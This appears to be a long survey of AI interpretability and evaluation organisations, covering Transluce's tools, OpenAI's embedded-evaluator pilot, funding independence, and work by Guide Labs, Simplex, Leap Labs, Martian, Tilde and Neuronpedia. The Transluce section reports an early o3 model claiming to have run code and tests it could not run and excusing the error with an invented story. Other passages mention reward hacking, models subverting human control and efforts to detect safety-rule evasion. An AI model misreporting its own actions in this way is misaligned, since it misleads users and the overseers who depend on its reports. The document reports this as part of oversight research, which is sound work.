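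Switching neurons off tests their effects more directly. Transluce built an interface for this, and a commenter on Transluce's letter used it to ask Llama how many r's are in "berry". Llama answered zero, and the interface showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "rs" can stand for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The example illustrates the tool's purpose, though a single corrected answer proves little.

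Transluce later produced stronger evidence that individual neurons are worth studying. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), Aryaman Arora and colleagues traced which neurons a model uses to make a verb agree with its subject, and found that about a hundred were enough to control the result. They concluded that neurons can give explanations as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, about a year before Cammarata's essay made a similar idea famous.

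### Why move from neurons to behaviour?

Another commenter on the 2024 letter asked how Transluce's approach would work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights aren't public. The neuron tools don't work on these models unless the company gives access. But anyone can study how the models behave, and Transluce has put more and more of its effort into doing so.

Its main tool for this is Docent, which it launched in 2025. An AI agent working on a long task can leave a transcript of hundreds of pages, and a single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. A researcher can describe a behaviour, such as cheating on a test, in plain language, and Docent uses language models to search all the transcripts for it and group similar cases.

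In April 2025 Transluce used Docent to study an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers noticed that it often claimed to have done things it couldn't do. They had given it no way to run code, but when one of them asked for a large random prime number, it supplied a number divisible by 3 and described the software tests it had supposedly run. When the researcher pointed out the error, o3 attributed it to a copying mistake and said it had lost the real prime. In other conversations it claimed to have run calculations on its own laptop.

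To see whether these were isolated cases, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet hold many conversations with o3 and other OpenAI models and try to draw out similar claims. They then used Docent to sort the transcripts. The reasoning models made up actions more often than the ordinary GPT models did. This doesn't show how often users would have met the problem, since Claude was looking for it and OpenAI could still change o3 before release.

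Transluce suggested two causes that are specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards correct final answers may not reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. After each turn of the conversation, o3 also lost access to its private reasoning, so when a user later asked how it had reached an answer, it may have invented a plausible account. Both explanations make sense, but Transluce couldn't test either without OpenAI's training records and the model's hidden reasoning.

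Since then the lab has also begun investigating real incidents of AI misbehaviour, and has studied rogue agents, manipulation and risks to children. It also trains models for oversight. One of these, the Predictive Concept Decoder (2025), has two parts. The first compresses another model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the second receives only that list and answers questions about what the model will do. Training rewards accurate answers, so the list has to carry the relevant information. The system could detect some attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and some cases in which a model had used a secret hint, but it still needs access to the model's activations.

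### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI's embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside the company, give Transluce some of the access it lacked in the o3 study. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, examining the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will get a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, along with the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from past training runs.

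OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but there are two restrictions on what it can publish. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a category broad enough to cover a lot of evidence. Transluce also can't publish any results on internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, but the public won't find out if the newest internal model is the most deceptive.

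Eight weeks earlier, Steinhardt and Schwettmann had asked for more than this. They both signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of outside evaluators, according to its *Governance* page. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. They would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect a short list of interests such as security and privacy. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's.

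The pilot does better on the letter's conditions about money, all of which Transluce meets. The signatories said that no AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates, and that its pay should never depend on its findings.

### Is Goodfire an evaluator or a contractor?

Goodfire has a different role in the programme. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

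It's unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. Mowshowitz infers from the kind of work involved that Goodfire is acting as a contractor, but he doesn't cite a fee. If OpenAI does pay, Goodfire would have a commercial interest, which Transluce has avoided, in keeping OpenAI happy.

Goodfire turned down OpenAI's approach about an acquisition because it thought it could do more good on its own, according to Mowshowitz's summary of The Information's reporting. Given the price under discussion, that is some evidence of independence. But Anthropic may still own part of Goodfire, which is now examining training runs at OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Even a small stake would fit poorly with the evaluators' condition on ownership. The arrangement could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of a public check on the company.

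### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several people who think the November programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four outside groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees know where to look and can tell an evaluator what is missing from the official records.

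Tomek Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he isn't neutral. But he knows what such work requires, having been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated an attack by its AI systems on the company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz, who is a little more generous, welcomes the programme, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, and hopes it will lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

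OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

No standard binds the industry, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published one for outside evaluations in December 2025, and its September letter specifically covered embedded evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has also gone further, at least on paper. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access.

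The first dispute came within weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert human control in training, testing and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Whoever is right, Transluce could run into the same problem, because OpenAI also makes the final decision on Transluce's access.

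### What can a nonprofit protect?

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out any funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a research topic off limits. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. It may accept payment from AI companies for evaluations if it discloses the payment, but it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.

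The policy also requires Transluce to publish the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, none came from the developers themselves, but 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. These figures leave out former employees, who may still own a lot of stock, because the policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated.

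More than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people whose wealth probably depends on the companies it evaluates, and Anthropic's staff gave over five times as much as OpenAI's. Nobody has shown that this has influenced Transluce's findings, and donors can't dictate them. Still, a reader of a harsh report on OpenAI would want to know that employees of its main rival had paid for much of the lab's work. The policy requires Transluce to disclose this kind of funding alongside its results. Readers can then discount a finding if they think they should, but Transluce would still lose the money if the donors lost interest.

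Charitable status doesn't give Transluce access to OpenAI either. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but haven't settled the details. Transluce needs OpenAI's consent for it, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel even though it takes no fee. Its best protection is probably the right to publish what OpenAI refused to show it, because a long list of refusals would embarrass OpenAI.

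## What are the smaller groups trying to show?

Goodfire and Transluce mostly examine models that are already trained. Julius Adebayo of Guide Labs thinks this is the wrong place to start, and his doubts go back to his research on image classifiers.

### Guide Labs

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested pictures called saliency maps by scrambling networks' learned numbers layer by layer and by training networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If a saliency map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a lot in both cases.

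Maps based on plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised layers. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without learning anything. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the bird in the picture was still visible after several rounds of randomising, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

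Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, argues that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but not systems people can reliably steer. Guide Labs therefore trains its models to use concepts that people have named in advance. As Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, software first labels the training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A language model normally turns text into a list of numbers, h, and uses the list to score every possible word. Just before the scoring, Guide Labs inserts a concept module that rewrites the list as a sum:

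h = k + u + ε

Here k holds the named concepts, u holds further concepts the model learns on its own, and ε is whatever remains. The scoring step is linear, so the contributions add up exactly. Suppose the word "lion" scores 5, of which the wildlife concept supplies 3, other concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. If you suppress the wildlife concept, the score falls to 2 and the model will probably output another word. Training also drops the remainder at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

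Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the company's first large model of this kind in February. In June, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announced the launch of an invitation-only chatbot that runs on the model. Users can click on a piece of an answer to see which concepts produced it, then amplify or suppress them. Plant and Guo asked about African fauna, amplified "Marine Sea Life" and got an answer about fish. They also asked for a description of a computer scientist, and the chatbot described a man. When they suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender neutral, and they concluded that people could be more confident using the chatbot for hiring. That doesn't follow, since a model can avoid the word "he" and still prefer male candidates.

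Clarity also shows passages from the training data that resemble the answer. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Adebayo and their colleagues, does not claim that these passages caused the answer, though they are easy to mistake for its sources.

The report also compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of tests.

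| Model | Base version (%) | Version trained to follow instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling does about as well as models from 2023, and its instruction-following version is more than 20 points behind Llama 3. Interpretability isn't the only reason for the gap, since the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and Guide Labs made a mistake in Steerling's first training run. Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, and late in that run the company hid too many of them, which damaged the model's general knowledge. Further training with a better schedule and a new mix of data raised its MMLU score by 17 points.

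A fairer way to measure the concept module's penalty is to train similar models with and without it. Ismail and colleagues did this at a range of sizes and found a small penalty that stayed constant as the models grew. Their measures of interpretability improved with more computing power. This is the company's best result, but the company took the measurements itself, and the interpretability measures test the same properties that the training rewards.

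Named and discovered concepts overlapped more after instruction training, which produced the version that people chat with. The loss that measures this overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9. About 89% of each prediction went through the concept module, slightly more than before. If information about a named concept is also present in the discovered ones, suppressing the named one may not remove it.

Guide Labs makes its safety argument in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which proposes tracing a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, to the concepts behind it, then suppressing those concepts without retraining the model. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to display the right concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't really affect its decisions.

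The arithmetic addresses part of the objection, because the concepts do change the word scores, though only at the last step. Everything before the concept module is still an ordinary network, so a user can learn that "wildlife" favoured "lion" without learning why the network activated "wildlife". The named concepts are also mostly topics, so they can show that an answer is about medicine but probably not that the model represents the answer as false.

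### Simplex

Guide Labs picks many of a model's concepts in advance. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers of Simplex instead want to predict what structure a model will form when nobody tells it what to represent. Their theory comes from computational mechanics, which *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes as a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes.

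Imagine a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states: S₀, in which it is about to print the 0, S₁, in which it is about to print the 1, and Sᵣ, in which it is about to print the random digit. If you start reading in the middle, you don't know which state the machine is in, but each new digit gives you a clue. The best possible reader keeps a probability for each state and updates them all with every symbol x:

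η' = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The row η holds the old probabilities and η' the new ones. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances that the machine, from each state, prints x and moves to each possible next state. The **1** is a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction adds up the entries on top, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

If η starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for S₀, S₁ and Sᵣ and you see a 0, the machine must have been in S₀ or Sᵣ. From S₀, it always prints 0 and moves to S₁, which contributes 1/3 to S₁. From Sᵣ, it prints 0 half the time and moves to S₀, which contributes 1/6 to S₀. The result is (1/6, 1/3, 0), whose entries add up to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 gives η' = (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next digit is 1, the machine must have been in S₁, so it is now certainly in Sᵣ.

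A language model learns only to predict the next symbol, without being told about hidden states. But to keep predicting well, it needs more information than the next prediction requires. For example, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "01", and also after "10" with nothing before it. After "01" and one more digit, however, the machine always prints a 0, whereas after "10" and one more digit it may print either. A model that didn't keep track of this difference would make worse predictions one step later.

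In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models keep this information. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from a different three-state machine. With three states, every possible set of probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the theory predicted that the points for this machine would form a fractal. The researchers then looked at the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Using linear regression, they found a plane within its 64 dimensions on which the activations formed almost exactly the predicted fractal.

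A flexible enough method can find a pattern in anything, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which activations belonged to which probabilities, the fractal collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

Another machine printed two random bits, followed by a third bit showing whether the first two differed. Here many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the model's activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. Rick Goldstein had hand-built a transformer that solves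 this task perfectly without storing beliefs in such a simple form, so the result reflects what training tends to produce, not just what the task requires.

These machines had three to five hidden states and printed two or three different symbols. Shai and colleagues also showed that the beliefs were present but not how the model calculated them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explained part of the calculation. The model's attention mechanism adds up the effects of earlier symbols, giving less weight to distant ones. This produces a different fractal partway through the network, and later processing turns it into the right one.

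The evidence from larger models is thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which Simplex supported, searched for similar shapes in language models trained on ordinary text. Several candidates seemed to match, but only one was supported by both its ability to predict text and experiments that changed the activations.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) got a clearer result by using text made for the experiment, in which a hidden variable with eight states shaped the writing. A model trained on this text tracked the probabilities of those states, though less precisely than an ideal reader would. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that large models can also form such structures from the prompt, without further training.

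Shai considers AI safety urgent and wants principled methods for controlling advanced systems, according to *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, a mentor profile from the AI safety training programme MATS. A theory that predicts a model's internal structure from its training data would help, because researchers would know what to look for before they examined the model. But nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary language, and there would be far too many to fit in the residual stream. A real model must therefore compress its beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet predict what it will discard.

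### Leap Labs

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while searching for prompts that would make a language model produce a chosen word. They grouped the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how similar their internal representations were, and odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" kept appearing near the centres of the groups. When they asked OpenAI's models to repeat these strings, the models responded with unrelated words, evasions or insults.

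The likely cause is that some of the strings appeared too rarely in the training text for the models to learn much about them. These were the usernames of people who had spent years counting upwards together on Reddit, and they were common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get their own tokens. Sander Land and Max Bartolo later found undertrained tokens in many other models, in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024).

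Ordinary tests would probably never have included these strings, and Rumbelow founded Leap Labs partly to find such surprises before a model goes into use. She planned an "interpretability engine" that would take almost any model and return a readable account of what it had learned. In *Prototype Generation* (2023), Arush Tagade and Rumbelow did part of this for image classifiers. They adjusted an image until the classifier strongly associated it with one category, while keeping the internal activations close to those for real photographs. The resulting images could reveal flaws in a classifier, such as relying on the background to recognise an object.

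The company has since turned to science. Its Discovery Engine trains a model on a researcher's data and then interprets the model to suggest patterns worth investigating. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (2025), the company's own evaluation, compared it with five published studies and reported that it predicted the outcomes at least as well in each. This is a good use of interpretability, and Goodfire is pursuing something similar in medicine, but it is quite different from checking advanced AI for dangerous behaviour. A pattern that helps a model predict may be a coincidence in the data, so scientists still have to test it experimentally.

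### Martian

Martian's router predicts how well each of several AI models would answer a request, then sends the request to the one that offers the best value. Suppose a strong model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and costs 10 cents, while a cheap one has an 80% chance and costs 1 cent. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the customer, the strong model yields 45 − 10 = 35 cents on average and the cheap one yields 40 − 1 = 39 cents, so the router picks the cheap one. If a correct answer is worth $2, the router picks the strong one.

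Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, Martian's founders, present the router as the first product of "model mapping", their plan to translate models into forms that are easier to analyse. They reason that if you can predict what a model will do without running it, you must understand something about it.

Their own field shows why this is too generous. *RouterBench* (2024), which Upadhyay co-wrote, collected more than 405,000 results from language models for testing routers. One of the routers it tested finds similar past questions and averages each model's scores on them, so a router can predict which models will do well without using any information about what happens inside them. The simple routers also did not clearly beat a baseline that ignored the question and mixed models to fit a budget. Martian's commercial router may do better, but the company has not published how it works.

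Martian has done other work that is closer to interpretability research. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues found a way to translate one model's activations into another's. They could then find a change to one model's activations that made it refuse harmful requests, translate that change, and apply it to the other model. If this works reliably for much larger models, developers could work out safety fixes on small, cheap models and transfer them to large ones.

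### Tilde

Tilde began with a practical problem of a kind that Martian's router does not address. Benchify, which tests software automatically, had a language model that kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, even when instructed not to. In *Sieve* (2024), Adam Karvonen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to regular expressions and suppressed them only when they were active. This worked better than the alternatives they tried and did little harm to the rest of the code. The result was useful because sparse autoencoders had often done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, but it concerned one narrow behavior and came from the company selling the method.

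Tilde's focus has since moved. In 2025 it released Activault, open-source software that stores activations in cheap cloud storage so that researchers don't have to recompute them for every experiment. Another release, MoMoE, reduces the memory needed to train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. MoMoE is useful to anyone training these models, not just interpretability researchers.

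The company has generally argued for interpretability as a way to control and improve models, and it emphasizes catastrophic risk less than Goodfire's founders do. That is a reasonable basis for a business, but it is unclear whether its work will help safety more than capabilities. Cheaper training seems likely to help capabilities more.

### Decode Research

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which volunteers suggested what a language model's neurons responded to. He hoped it would bring more people into AI safety research. It has since become the field's main public reference library. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most strongly, a description, usually written by an AI model, and the words it makes more or less likely. Visitors can search for a concept, enter their own text to see which features it activates, or strengthen a feature and watch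 the model's answer change.

Large laboratories also use Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind worked with Neuronpedia on the 2024 release of Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. In 2025 researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with Decode on tools for tracing how features lead to an output, and Neuronpedia hosts the resulting diagrams. Lin made the site's code open source that year.

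Shared infrastructure matters because it lets researchers reuse each other's computation. A student with a laptop can look up a feature that would have taken a cluster of expensive chips to find, and a sceptic can check whether an example featured in a paper behaves as described. The site also lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, including Lin, compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that those with better scores on the usual measures weren't reliably more useful in practice.

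AI models write most of Neuronpedia's labels, and a label can sound right but fail to describe what a feature does, as Huang, Potts and their colleagues found with OpenAI's neuron descriptions. A researcher may then build an experiment on a wrong label. But the evidence is on the same page as the label, so anyone who doubts it can test it by entering a few sentences.
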